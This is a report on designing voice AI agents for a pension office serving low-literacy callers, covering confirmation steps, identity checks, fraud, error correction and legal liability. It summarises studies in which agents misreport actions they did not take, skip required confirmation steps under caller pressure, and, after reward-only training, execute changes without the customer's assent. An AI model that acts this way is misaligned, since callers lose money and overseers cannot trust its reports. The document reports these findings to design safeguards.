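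The teach-back question tests whether she knows where her money will go, but not whether she understands the recording or the check with her bank, where a misunderstanding would do less harm. It also gives some warning of a problem with capacity to consent, since a caller who agrees to everything will struggle to answer it.

Whether people can freely refuse depends more on the alternatives the office offers than on the wording of the request. Someone who refuses the bank check may have to pay a bus fare and lose a day's work, so a clerk should be able to offer an easier option, such as showing the card to a village official.

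The script is weakest at confirming that the right person is speaking. A nephew who has her pension card and knows her date of birth could pass the identity check and answer every question correctly. The bank's reply would stop him from sending the pension to an account in his own name, but not to an account in her name that he controls. If a second voice supplies the answers, or the caller can't say which bank she uses, the agent should leave the request unsigned and have a clerk speak to her.

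## Confirming actions that change money or entitlements

A widow's consent allows the pension office to change her account, but the result may still not be what she wanted. The agent may have prepared the wrong change, a neighbour may have said "yes" instead of her, or the pension system may reject the request after the agent has told her it went through. The agent has to catch these errors during the call or soon after it.

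### The procedure

A safe confirmation has seven steps. The times below are estimates for one simple change.

| Step | Reason | Extra time | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the change without making it | The office can drop a draft at no cost | 3 seconds | Records change before callers agree |
| State the effect in plain words | A caller can judge an effect more easily than a ten-digit number | 12 seconds | Callers ask what the agent means |
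| Ask a question that "yes" can't answer | A polite "yes" shows nothing about understanding | 15 seconds | Many callers say "yes" anyway |
| Check identity again | A thief has most to gain at this point | 25 seconds | Pensioners report changes they never requested |
| Make the change through code that blocks it without recorded assent | A language model may skip a step | 10 seconds | The log shows a change with no assent |
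| Report only what the system's result shows | The caller can't see the record | 5 seconds | The agent's words and the record disagree |
| Offer a way to cancel | Some errors come to light only after the call | 10 seconds | Cancellations arrive after the money has gone |

Together the steps take about 80 seconds. If the widow loses 600 minutes to a wrong change, as in the earlier example, the procedure saves time on average as long as it prevents at least one wrong change in every 450 calls.

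The draft should hold the old details, the new ones and the date the change would start. The agent should use the draft, not the conversation, to tell the widow what the change will do, so that she hears what the office will save. If she corrects anything, the agent updates the draft and states the effect again.

The agent checked the caller's identity before opening her file. It does a stricter check before redirecting her pension, because a thief would gain far more by redirecting the payments than by learning why they stopped. Waiting until this point also means that callers who only have a question don't have to pass the stricter check.

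Before the code makes the change, it should confirm that the caller passed the identity check, that she agreed after hearing what the change would do, and that nobody has altered the draft since. If any of these conditions fails, the code should not make the change, even if the language model requests it. Where a clerk has to approve changes, the same code controls which requests reach the clerk.

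The agent should say "sent", "approved" or "changed" only when that word matches the system's latest result. It also has to check the right records. In the utility-billing test by Meyer and colleagues, every agent failed three tasks in which the customer's bill was up to date but an instalment on a payment plan was overdue. One tool returned zero for the bill, and the agents repeated that figure without checking the plan.

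Cancelling a request should be easier than changing where a pension is paid. If someone wrongly cancels the widow's request, she may wait longer for her money, but if someone wrongly redirects her pension, she may lose it. So the basic identity check is enough to cancel a request, as long as the office then contacts her about it.

### Polite agreement

People often say "yes" to an official without agreeing. They may want to be polite, hide their confusion or finish the call, and sometimes "yes" only means "I'm listening". Even in the room-booking calls that Bohus studied, users didn't correct some of the errors that the system explicitly asked them to confirm. A pensioner who depends on the office for her income has more reason than they did to go along with a mistake.

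Repeating the account number isn't enough, because the number can be correct even when the agent has misunderstood the change. Suppose a man in hospital wants one payment sent to his sister's account. The agent takes this as a permanent change of bank and correctly reads back her account number. He says "yes", and all his later payments go to her as well. If the agent had said, "From now on, the money will no longer go to your old bank," he would have had a chance to correct the mistake.

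Stating the effect can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the request, picked the wrong benefit or made a temporary change permanent. It may also reveal that the caller has misunderstood what the change will do. If the widow hears "your next pension will go to the new bank", she may ask about the two missed payments, which the change might not release.

The agent should say what will stop as well as what will start, because a caller who wants the new arrangement may not have thought about losing the old one. Two short sentences are enough. A full list of consequences would be as hard to remember as the menus that callers struggled with in older phone systems.

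The widow won't notice a wrong digit from hearing the effect, because the name of the bank stays the same. So the agent also needs to read the number back, using the methods for exact details described earlier.

### What each form of confirmation catches

The ratings in this table follow from how each method works. No published study appears to have compared all six with low-literacy callers.

| Form | Misheard digit | Wrong action | Polite "yes" | Voice in the background | Impostor |
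|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain yes or no | No | No | No | No | No |
| Read-back | Often | Rarely | No | No | No |
| Teach-back | No | Often | Often | Often | No |
| Key press | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| PIN | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, unless he knows it |
| Delayed execution | If someone checks in time | If someone checks in time | If someone checks in time | If someone checks in time | If the office reaches the real pensioner |

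A plain "Shall I go ahead?" is enough for booking an appointment, because the caller can easily change it. To change a pension account, the office needs read-back for the account number, teach-back for the effect of the change, and a PIN or similar proof of identity. A key press is useful for the final agreement because the system could mistake speech from a television for a spoken "yes". But a caller may press 1 out of politeness as readily as she says "yes", so the key press can't replace teach-back.

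Delayed execution means the office waits before a change takes effect, so that someone can still stop it. This only works if the pensioner learns about the change in time. In October 2023, someone called the US Social Security Administration (SSA) and changed a Nebraska woman's bank details and address. The agency mailed its notice to the new address, in North Carolina, and her next payment of $1,084 did not reach her. The SSA Office of the Inspector General describes the case in *Direct Deposit Changes by Social Security Administration 800-number Staff* (2025).

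An office should therefore notify the pensioner through the contact details it held before the call, using a spoken message if the pensioner can't read. If a caller asks to change both her phone number and her bank details, a clerk should handle the request.

A delay also hurts the widow, who has already missed two payments. The waiting period should end before the next payment run. If the run is too soon for that, a clerk can check the change the same day.

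### Simulated card and billing calls

Two tests show why the office shouldn't leave these steps to a language model's judgement. In *VAmoS Bench*, published in July 2026, eleven agents handled 3,300 simulated calls to a fictional bank about freezing, cancelling, replacing or activating credit cards. Each agent completed between 43% and 71% of its calls.

All 33 calls in which the caller falsely claimed to be a branch manager ended correctly. But under pressure, the agents often skipped the bank's required offer to freeze a lost card before replacing it. They handled only 1 of 33 calls correctly when the caller demanded a replacement without a freeze, and 13 of 33 when an impatient caller tried to skip the offer. A pension agent could likewise skip the explanation when a hurried caller says, "Just change it."

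The researchers also found at least 27 cases in which an agent's words didn't match its actions or the account record. In 14 of them, nothing in the system supported the agent's claim. In four, the agent contradicted the system's result, and in the other nine it spoke too soon or misdescribed the account. One agent told a caller that it had cancelled a pending card and ordered another, but it had only ordered the new card.

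These cases make up less than 1% of the calls, and ten of the eleven agents had at least one. The true number is probably higher, because the count includes only failures whose written explanation clearly described a mismatch.

A harder successor by Meyer and colleagues came out in September 2026 and tested utility-billing calls. Each caller made two to four requests, and the systems completed 29.1% of calls overall. The tasks and systems differed from those in the earlier test, so the lower completion rate doesn't show that voice agents got worse or exactly how much harder the calls were.

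Agents completed 56.3% of calls with two requests but only 23.8% of those with four. If a customer confirmed an action and then moved on to something else, the agent sometimes failed to carry out the action. So if the widow asks about a supplement while the agent is changing her account, the agent should finish or cancel the change before answering.

The background sound made an even larger difference.

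| Background | Calls completed |
|---|---|
| Quiet | 38.7% |
| Street noise | 41.4% |
| Café chatter | 27.4% |
| Television | 8.6% |

Street noise did no apparent harm, so the problem was mainly other people's speech. Agents mistook the television for the caller and either answered it or cut off their own replies. Better settings might help, because the researchers had left noise reduction off in some systems. But a widow who shares a room with her family may be calling in conditions closer to the television test than the quiet one.

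The callers in these two tests were programs ringing about credit cards and electricity bills, not people claiming welfare. The tests are good evidence that agents skip steps and misreport results, but the completion rates don't predict how many pensioners would succeed. Neither test required callers to confirm with the keypad, so the benefit of keypad confirmation is still unmeasured.

### The widow's call in full

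Suppose the widow has keyed in her new account number and the agent has read it back correctly. Her old account was at Farmers' Bank and her new one is at Rampur Bank. She chose a four-digit PIN for the pension line at an earlier visit to the post office. A neighbour is sitting beside her.

| Step | The agent says | What the agent hears | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | "I have your new number. I haven't changed anything yet." | "All right," from the widow | Saves a draft beside the old details |
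| State the effect | "Your pension will go to Rampur Bank. It will no longer go to Farmers' Bank." | "Yes, yes," from the neighbour | Ignores it, because the agent hasn't asked for agreement |
| Check understanding | "I want to check that I said that clearly. Which bank will your next pension go to?" | "Yes!" from the neighbour | Finds no bank in the answer |
| Ask again | "I need to hear this from the person who gets the pension. Which bank will the money go to?" | "Rampur. The new one," from the widow | Matches the answer to the draft |
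| Check identity | "Now press your four secret numbers. Don't say them out loud." | Four key tones | Checks the PIN and keeps the tones out of the recording |
| Ask for agreement | "Shall I send this change to the clerk? Press 1 to send it, or 2 to stop." | "Yes, send it," from the neighbour | Keeps waiting for a key |
| Wait | "Please press 1 or 2 yourself. Take your time." | The tone for 1 | Records her agreement and sends the draft |
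| Report the result | "The clerk has your request. Your account hasn't changed yet." | "When will it change?" from the widow | Looks up the clerk's deadline |
| Answer and offer to cancel | "The clerk should decide by Thursday. Ring this number on Friday and I'll tell you. To stop the change before then, ring and say 'stop'." | "All right," from the widow | Keeps the request open to cancellation |

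The neighbour says "yes" three times, but each time the system requires a bank's name or a keypress instead, so his answer fails. This works without the agent recognising his voice, which matters because software may not tell two people on one phone apart.

The agent should stop the change when it hears "no" or "wait", whoever says it. It can then ask the widow whether she wants to continue, and a needless pause takes only a few seconds. A television would sometimes trigger such a pause, so after a second interruption the agent could ask her to move away from it or turn it off.

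The procedure can still fail if the neighbour takes the phone and knows the widow's PIN. The office would then depend on the clerk, the new bank's check of the account holder's name, and its message to the widow.

The agent's last statement is true, though less satisfying than "Your new account is ready". If the clerk rejects the request on Thursday, the widow will find out when she rings on Friday and can act before another payment date passes.

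### India's voice payments

India has more experience than most countries with moving money by phone. People mainly use its instant payment system, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), through smartphone apps. In March 2022 the central bank and the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, launched UPI 123PAY for people with basic phones. NPCI later added Hello! UPI, which lets people give payment instructions in their own words. The table shows what the payer does in each service.

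| Service | What the payer hears or sees | What the payer says or enters |
|---|---|---|
| UPI 123PAY, dial-in line | Spoken prompts in a language she chooses | Says or types her bank's name during set-up, and enters her PIN to pay |
| UPI 123PAY, missed call | A return call that asks for her PIN | Rings a number shown in the shop, hangs up, then enters her PIN when the phone rings |
| UPI 123PAY, sound | A tone from the shop's device, then a spoken confirmation | Presses hash after the tone, then enters the amount and her PIN |
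| Hello! UPI, by phone | Spoken guidance and a spoken result | Says what she wants to pay |
| PhonePe's app for basic phones | Text on the screen | Enters the recipient, the amount and her PIN, then presses OK |

In the missed-call version, the shopkeeper enters the customer's phone number and the amount of the bill. The return call should read out the amount and the shop's name before prompting for the PIN. Otherwise, a customer who can't read the screen has to trust that the shopkeeper typed the right amount.

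NPCI prohibits the companies that run these services from storing users' PINs. The companies must also offer another way to answer when the software doesn't catch what a caller said, and block conference calls during a payment so that nobody can join the line unnoticed. NPCI's guide limits each payment to 5,000 rupees, but the guide is undated and the limit may have changed. A cap limits the loss from one wrong payment, but it would protect a pension account less, because one wrong change to the account can misdirect every later payment.

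UPI's voice payment service turns the caller's speech into text, translates it into English and then works out what the caller wants. NPCI's *Conversational Payments on UPI* warns that a misunderstanding could lead to a wrong payment, and that voice assistants have difficulty identifying who is speaking. The paper describes the service as relying solely on voice input, but that can't sensibly include the PIN, which NPCI's guide requires users of voice payments to enter securely.

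Few people used UPI 123PAY at first. Soon after its launch, the government told parliament that about 37,000 people had joined and made 21,833 successful payments, an average of less than one each. Lonkar, Menon and Pathak (2023) examined the dial-in line and reported that uptake was still slow in 2023. Callers often had to repeat their bank's name because of their accent or background noise. First-time users, especially those who struggled with numbers, needed help to enter their card details and create a PIN, and a dishonest helper could remember both.

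*Nearly 55.5 Crore Users Onboarded on UPI as of June* (News On AIR, 2026) reports that UPI as a whole had about 555 million users by June 2026 and handled 241.6 billion payments in the previous financial year. These totals don't show how many people pay by voice.

The newest service for basic phones doesn't use voice for payments. On 31 August 2026, the payments company PhonePe (2026) announced an app that comes installed on some Nokia, HMD, Lava and Itel phones and sends payments by text message. Users must read and accept the terms, check the payment details on the screen, and look at the next screen to see whether the payment worked. A voice agent in 13 languages explains how to set up the app and answers basic questions, but the company's instructions don't include it in the payment steps.

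Ojha (2026), in *UPI on a feature phone*, advises users to check the recipient's details before they approve a payment, but users who can't read the screen can't do this alone. Scanning a shop's payment code would at least save them from entering the recipient by hand, but only about 40% of basic phones have a camera. The app would be much safer for them if the existing voice agent also read out the recipient and the amount before they entered their PIN.

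### Proving who is calling

Many phone services identify callers by asking for personal details, which relatives and thieves may also know. Until April 2025, human staff on the US Social Security line could change a person's bank details after such a check. The SSA Office of the Inspector General listened to a random sample of 225 calls from October 2024 and found that staff had not properly checked the caller's identity in 77 of them, or 34%. Over the whole month, staff did not properly check the identity of an estimated 25,638 callers.

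The auditors found no sign that any of those 77 changes was fraudulent. But unauthorised changes had misdirected an estimated $2.2 million belonging to about 1,197 people, based on a separate sample from October to December 2023. The agency had still not recovered roughly $2 million of it by April 2025.

These two findings are consistent if fraud is rare but expensive. If staff made changes at the same rate in both years, about one change in 190 was unauthorised, so a sample of 77 would probably contain none. Victims lost an average of about $1,850, at least until the agency replaced the payment. In April 2025, 19 of 82 sampled victims were still waiting for a replacement.

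The auditors couldn't tell whether better checks would have stopped the 2023 thefts, because the agency had kept its recordings for only 60 days. In 2012, the SSA Office of the Inspector General had already concluded that the controls on phone changes were "not fully effective".

An office therefore can't assume that sending a caller to a clerk solves the identity problem. The clerk's software, like the agent's, should block the change until the identity check succeeds. This would keep staff from skipping the check, but an impostor who knows the answers could still pass it. The audit cites a single data breach that exposed about 145.5 million Social Security numbers.

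An agent can also accidentally help an impostor by revealing which detail they got wrong. In *VAmoS Bench*, agents handled only 13 of 33 calls correctly when the caller tried to find this out. The tool should hide which detail failed, as the tool in the utility-billing test did.

A PIN is better than personal details because it isn't in the widow's papers or old records. Government Executive (2025) reported that in mid-2025 Social Security staff had instructions to ask for a PIN before changing bank details by phone, with limited exceptions. Callers who couldn't pass the check or use the website had to prove their identity at an office, a serious obstacle for someone who can't read or travel easily.

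The pension office can reduce that obstacle by letting people set a PIN wherever they already show their pension card, such as the post office. The widow should type it herself, without a helper, and choose digits other than her birthday. Many people will forget a PIN they use once a year, so the office needs to let them reset it in person near their homes. If it reset PINs by phone after checking personal details, a thief who knew those details could get around the PIN.

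Voice matching compares a caller's voice with a sample stored earlier. It may suit someone who can't read, because she has nothing to remember. But a match doesn't prove that the widow is on the line, because other software can now copy a voice from a short recording. A thief could make a copy of her voice say any sentence the agent asks for.

Voice matching can also reject the real widow if she has a cold or a bad connection. A mismatch could prompt a clerk to look more closely, but a match should never authorise a change on its own. The office should also guard its call recordings, since a thief could use them to copy callers' voices.

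### Recognising a genuine service

The widow also has to know that she is talking to the pension office. A fraudster can copy the agent's voice and script, and fake the number that appears on her phone. Warnings about bad spelling or odd web addresses don't help someone who can't read.

The simplest protection is for the pensioner to make the call herself, using a number from a trusted source. The Reserve Bank of India tells users of the dial-in payment line to ring a predetermined number, and it advertises a helpline on digital payments with a short number, 14431, that is easy to remember and dial. The pension office could print its own short number in large digits on the pension card and have post office staff help people save it.

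Customers who use India's missed-call payments learn a riskier habit, which is to enter their PIN when the phone rings. A fraudster could ring at the right moment and ask for the PIN. A pension line that hangs up and rings callers back to save them money would have the same problem. A toll-free number is safer for any call that involves a PIN.

The office can then give everyone one rule: "We will never ask for your PIN when we ring you." The agent should repeat it at the end of calls, and the office should announce it on the radio. If a clerk needs to ring the widow about her request, he can tell her there is news and ask her to call the number on her card.

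Some people won't be able to ring back easily, so the office could also let callers choose an ordinary word, such as "mango", at the end of a call. Any clerk who rang later would have to say the word first. A fraudster wouldn't know it unless they had heard the earlier call, as a neighbour who sat through it would have. Nobody seems to have tested this with low-literacy callers, so the office should check whether they remember the word and hang up on anyone who gets it wrong.

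## Correcting errors after the call

The checks made during a call can miss a wrong account number. Suppose the widow presses 5 where her card has a 9, and doesn't notice the mistake when the agent reads the number back. The clerk finds that the request matches the recording, because the widow entered the wrong number herself. The office can't check account holders' names with banks. The widow has no document she can read, so she will first learn that something is wrong when a payment doesn't arrive.

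### What each day of delay costs

If her pension is 3,000 rupees a month and the office sends the two missed payments with the next one, she will receive 9,000 rupees.

| Day | What happens | What it takes to correct the error then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent saves the wrong number | A minute of the call |
| 3 | The clerk approves the change | One phone call |
| 20 | The office sends 9,000 rupees to a stranger | Recovering the money or paying twice |
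| 24 | She travels to the bank, finds nothing and assumes the payment is late | The same, and she has lost 400 rupees in fares and wages |
| 31 | She rings the office, and a clerk finds the wrong digit | The same |
| 50 | The next monthly payment reaches her | – |

She has already borrowed 6,000 rupees at 5% interest a month to replace the missed payments. Each day after day 20 costs her another 10 rupees in interest, and she has to borrow about 100 rupees more a day to live on. By day 50 she has paid 300 rupees in extra interest and owes another 3,000.

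The cost to the office jumps on day 20, when the payment goes out, so checks are most valuable before the first payment to a new account. After that, the office would help her more by paying her outside the monthly run than by investigating a few days faster.

### Finding the error

| Method | Would it catch her wrong digit? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check against bank records | Yes, if the bank returns the account holder's name | Some support from simulated calls that checked each value |
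| Follow-up call before the change takes effect | Yes, if she enters the number again correctly | Proposal |
| Spoken summary she can replay | Only if she compares it with her card | Some callers to a Pakistani complaint line wanted to replay messages |
| Message for a trusted person to read out | Only if that person also sees the card | Many people already rely on helpers, but nobody seems to have tested this use |
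| Staff review of risky calls | No, because the recording matches the record | US auditors found missed identity checks this way |

The automatic check should come first because the caller doesn't have to do anything. Some Indian institutions send one rupee to a new account and compare the name the bank returns with the one in their records. Names can be spelled in several ways, so a clerk should review any mismatch before a request is rejected. Software can also flag an account that receives several people's pensions, since it may belong to a dishonest helper.

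In a follow-up call, the agent should have the caller key in the number again and compare the two entries. It shouldn't read the number out and ask whether it is right, since she has already let a wrong number pass. As with any call about her request, the office should have her ring back on the phone number on her pension card.

If this step takes two minutes per change, catches half of the remaining errors and saves 600 minutes for each error caught, it is worthwhile when more than about one change in 150 is still wrong. An office with a good name check may need it only for callers whose speech the software often misrecognizes.

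The spoken summary should pause after each digit so the caller can follow along on the card with her finger. Staff review suits other errors, such as a misheard answer or someone else supplying the details. It also requires that the recording still exist, which was a problem in the Social Security audit. An office should keep recordings for at least as long as callers can complain, and until any open complaint is closed.

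### Messages that other people can hear

A message that names the pension, the bank and the amount tells everyone who shares the phone that money is coming. A vague message, such as "Please ring us", sounds like fraud, and the user may ignore it. During the first call, the agent can ask the user what the message may mention, when to ring and whether somebody else may hear it.

If she chooses a trusted person to receive the message, it has to contain enough detail for that person to check the change. Showing only the last four digits protects her privacy, but it would reveal only four in ten single-digit errors in a ten-digit number. She could agree to have the whole number sent to a daughter and only a neutral message sent to the shared phone. Neither message should ever contain a PIN or a code that lets the reader approve the change.

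A go-between may also help people who are afraid to report a mistake. Big Issue quotes a British community worker, Cho, who has noticed that people worry the information they share will affect their benefits. Cho's organisation holds workshops to explain new apps, and Cho says a "middle partner" always has to pass on the trust. A pension office could ask charities to help callers complain, as long as those charities don't also earn money from submitting the original forms.

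### Complaining by voice

Ejaz, Hussain and Raza ran Mehfil, a phone service for reporting local problems in Pakistan, for 41 days (*The Case for IVR-Based Citizen Journalism in Pakistan*, 2018). People rang, hung up and got a free call back. They could then press 5 and speak for up to a minute about a problem in their area. The service received 789 calls from 535 people, about matters such as bad roads, robberies and clinics without staff.

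The researchers discarded 472 of the calls (60%) because they were abusive, silent or inaudible. A pension line might get a much smaller share of such calls, because Mehfil was an option on an entertainment service and many callers may only have been exploring. But silence may also mean that a caller didn't know when to speak, so an agent should ask again before it closes an empty complaint.

Mehfil's greatest weakness was that nobody passed the complaints to the authorities. Ejaz and colleagues wanted to test demand, and say they have since run services that respond. Some callers asked for more time to speak and for the service to keep messages longer. One complained that the service deleted messages, so callers "cannot listen to them again".

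*Design and evaluation of an e-governance ICT solution* (Shah et al., 2025) tested a smartphone app that covers more of the process. A shopper photographs a vegetable, hears the official price and can record a complaint if the seller charges more. The shopper can later hear in Hindko, the local language, whether officials accepted the complaint.

All 40 participants finished all five tasks, 66% of the time on the first attempt. Making a complaint took an average of 3 minutes 14 seconds, compared with 2 minutes for the researcher who set the benchmark. Checking on a complaint took only 44 seconds. A spoken progress report therefore seems practical and could save a pensioner from ringing repeatedly to ask the same question.

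The results call for some caution because thirteen of the participants could read Urdu, everyone came from one district, and a researcher was there to help. The paper also reports conflicting averages for how often people asked for help with a complaint, 0.125 times in a table and 2.1 times in the text. The test measured whether people could use the app, but did not measure whether officials acted or overcharging fell.

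Neither project shows how often poor claimants contest an error, and none of the deployed voice services described earlier appears to publish that figure. Court cases are an unreliable guide because they involve people who persisted. An office can estimate the rate by checking a random sample of changed records for errors and seeing whether the affected callers complained. If it finds 20 errors and only five of those callers had complained, about three-quarters of the errors are missing from its complaint count.

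### Putting the record right

The office should let callers cancel a change before it takes effect. After that, restoring the old record may not help. The widow's old account is closed, so her next payment would bounce. The agent should put payments to the wrong account on hold and offer her cash at the post office until a clerk has confirmed the right number. But restoring the old account would correct the error for the man in hospital whose pension went permanently to his sister.

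The office should keep the wrong entry and mark it as corrected, because a clerk may need it to trace the money. In New Zealand's courts, a registrar can correct an entry in a criminal record, but the original has to stay on the record.

A New Zealand case also shows why correcting one person's file may not be enough. Allan Yorston found that a justice ministry report gave the wrong dates for his convictions. Software had replaced each conviction date with the sentencing date. The ministry gave him a report without the faulty column, but it was still considering what to do about the underlying fault when the High Court ruled. If a pension office traces an error to its software, it should find and contact everyone else the fault could have affected, without waiting for complaints.

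While a dispute is open, the office should pay the widow at least one month's pension. Otherwise she must go without the money during the office's investigation, as victims of the Social Security thefts did while they waited for replacement payments.

She also shouldn't have to explain everything again. When she says "the money hasn't come", the agent should open the earlier request and pass the clerk the old and new details, the recording, the approval and the payment trace. One clerk should stay responsible for the case until the caller confirms that the money has arrived. Because people wait a long time to reach a human on lines such as Social Security's, that clerk should ring her, with the usual message to call back on the number she knows.

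Callers need a simple way to start a correction. Shah et al. note that people who can't read may miss a written "undo" option and that few systems offer a good substitute. Saying "that's wrong" on the phone should start a correction at any point, including weeks after the original call.

### Responsibility for what the agent says

The best-known ruling is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case from British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that it was possible to travel first and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. Under the policy published elsewhere on the airline's website, the discount wasn't available after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following a link.

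The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called the tribunal's analysis rather superficial.

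Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A phone caller has no similar record unless the office keeps the recording and gives it to her or an adviser.

Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm reached a similar conclusion in May 2026. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot wrongly described its two directors as medical specialists. The clinic said the chatbot worked autonomously and had received only correct information. The court treated the answers as the clinic's own conduct, partly because the clinic had easily reprogrammed the chatbot after the complaint. The court allowed an appeal, so the ruling wasn't final as of June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

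A Munich court ruled in June that Google is responsible for its AI search summaries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). A warning to check the answers didn't protect the company, according to ASIS International, and Google said it would appeal. *The emerging common law of chatbots* (DLA Piper, 2026) found no similar US decision by June. But California has barred defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. English law is only beginning to settle the question, according to *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount* (New Law Journal, 2026).

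All of these rulings concern companies. Claims against public bodies are often harder to win, because a court may be unwilling to order a payment that the rules don't allow.

| Case | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 2026 | Ministry software produced inaccurate criminal records | Courts can review such records, but the claimant's appeal failed because the ministry had already corrected them |
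| England, 2023 | Officials repeatedly assured a claimant that her benefit was correct | The department couldn't reclaim the overpayment |
| New York, undated | Staff told a claimant to wait, and she missed the deadline for a hearing | She lost her appeal |

In the Court of Appeal of New Zealand's *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), the judges disagreed with a lower court that had called the reports too mechanical to review. They considered the ministry that runs the system ultimately responsible for its accuracy. The ministry had corrected the errors only after Yorston sued. The Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026) refused him a further appeal in July. The Court of Appeal's ruling supports the view that an office can't blame its software, but the case concerned records, not advice from a chatbot, and Yorston received no compensation.

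Williams's *Overpayments and 'legitimate expectation'* describes the English case, in which a woman known as K asked officials at least three times whether she should still receive benefit for a son on an apprenticeship, and they said yes each time. The High Court held that reclaiming the money would be unfair, though the department didn't have to keep paying her the wrong amount. The defence also applies only if the claimant disclosed the relevant facts and the official statement was clear, so a recording could decide the case.

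In *In re the Claim of Cahill*, a New York court held that misinformation from staff doesn't normally bind a government agency, so a claimant who misses a deadline because of wrong advice may have little protection. *Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky, 2023) proposes a partial remedy that would let people reasonably rely on automated guidance that doesn't depend on their answers to questions. This would cover a general statement of a deadline, but perhaps not an answer about a claimant's own file.

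Which? reports that GOV.UK Chat, a British government chatbot launched in May 2026, encourages people to check its answers through written links. In tests for LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the chatbot wrongly said that giving a house to a sister would create no capital gains tax. LITRG, which advises people on low incomes about tax, recommends taking screenshots and warns that taxpayers remain responsible for following the rules. A caller who can't read can't check or save answers this way, so a pension office shouldn't rely on a similar warning.

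### Human review and appeal

Callers can ask the office to correct a mistake, or they can appeal, which means asking somebody independent to review the office's decision. Appeals usually have a deadline. Callers can't be expected to know the difference, so the agent should record the date of any objection, tell the caller about the deadline and offer to start the appeal. It should never advise her to wait for the result of a complaint first. The New York claimant did not get her hearing because of that advice.

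In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the US Supreme Court held that states must offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their benefits. States also had to let recipients speak, because most couldn't write effectively. The Court later declined to require a prior hearing for disability benefits. Under the federal SNAP rules, people can request a hearing orally within 90 days. If they ask before the notice period for a cut ends, their benefits usually continue until the decision, although they may have to repay them if they lose.

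A pension office could let people request a review orally and continue their payments during the review. The reviewer should not be the clerk who approved the change, and should listen to the recording before reading the agent's summary.

### Who should bear the loss

The office should replace the widow's money first and then try to recover it from the bank, the supplier or whoever received it. The office chose the agent and its checks, while she couldn't see the record. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) adds that liability is an important way for the public to demand accuracy. If 2% of changes each misdirect 3,000 rupees, an office that replaces the money loses up to 60 rupees per change on average, so it has much more reason to pay for a name check than if callers bore the loss.

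This should apply even though the widow pressed the wrong key, because such mistakes are predictable and the office could have caught hers. It should not apply to a caller who knowingly gave false details.

Easy reversals and quick replacement payments could invite fraud, because a thief could claim to be correcting an error. The office can reduce much of this risk by treating a reversal like a cancellation. The basic identity check is enough to stop a payment, but choosing a new destination still requires the PIN, the bank check and a clerk. Restoring an old account also needs care, because a relative who used to take the caller's pension may control it.

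A false report could still leave a pensioner without money, so she should be able to collect a payment in person with her pension card. Someone might also falsely claim that a payment never arrived. The office can trace the payment, limit replacements to one month's pension and recover money paid on false claims from the claimant's later pensions. If the pension is 3,000 rupees a month and two of 22 claimants are lying, the office loses at most 6,000 rupees that month, while the 20 honest pensioners get a total of 60,000 rupees up to a month sooner.

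Slow reversals also help thieves, because stolen money is hard to recover, as the Social Security thefts showed. If a pensioner can stop a fraudulent change with one call before the payment goes out, the thief does not get the money.

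## Training the agent to ask, confirm and abstain

Asking an extra question during the call takes far less work than tracing a lost pension afterwards. An office has three ways to influence whether its agent asks that question. It can write code that limits what the agent can do, put instructions in the prompt (the text the language model reads before it replies), or train the model to change how it tends to respond.

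### Code, prompt or training

| Place | Suitable for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code outside the model | Rules without exceptions that software can check | No change goes to the clerk without recorded assent |
| Prompt | Facts and wording that the office often revises | The local name for a life certificate |
| Training | Judgements too varied to write down | Noticing that "yes, yes" doesn't answer the question |

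Prompts are the easiest of the three to write, but models often fail to follow them. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls them "Pretty Please" requests, which guide a model but don't guarantee its behavior. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, put an airline's policy in an agent's prompt and had the agent serve simulated customers. About 66% of its attempts to change a record broke the policy, or 37% on a more lenient reading of the confirmation rule. When code checked each attempt against rules drawn from the same policy, the share fell to 2.6%, and the agent completed at least as many tasks. In an online shop, the share fell from 31% to 7%.

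Code can also be wrong, even though it applies a rule the same way every time (*ToolGuardian*, 2026). The language model that drafted the rules turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the lookups that authenticate the user. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the airline drafts. An office can find many bad rules by testing them on recordings of successful calls. Yu and colleagues used this method to catch a rule that would have blocked 96% of the legitimate requests it applied to.

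A harder problem is that code usually can't tell whether the caller agreed. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, estimate that about two-thirds of the airline's requirements depend on what happened in the conversation, such as whether the customer said yes after hearing a summary. They had a second language model read the conversation before each change. With this check, the share of tasks that GPT 5.4 got right in all four attempts rose from 46% to 58%. But in a reimplementation by Yu and colleagues, a similar checker made simulations take 74% longer, which would mean more silence on a phone call.

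A pension office can more simply ask the widow to press a key, which code can check. Code should also handle checks on values, like those in FormBharo, and the prescribed routine that Ray and Barres tested for exact details.

The rule "never execute without assent" shouldn't rest on training alone, because training can remove the habit of asking. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on simulated shop customers and scored it only on the final state of the database. When they hid the customer's "yes" from the agent, the untrained model went ahead anyway 18% of the time and the trained one 78%, presumably because asking for confirmation didn't raise the score in training.

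### Three ways to train

Supervised training uses transcripts of good calls. The office shows the model a transcript up to one of the clerk's replies. The model gives a probability to each possible next word, and training adjusts the model to make the clerk's actual words more likely. After many examples, the model tends to ask "Which bank?" where a good clerk would.

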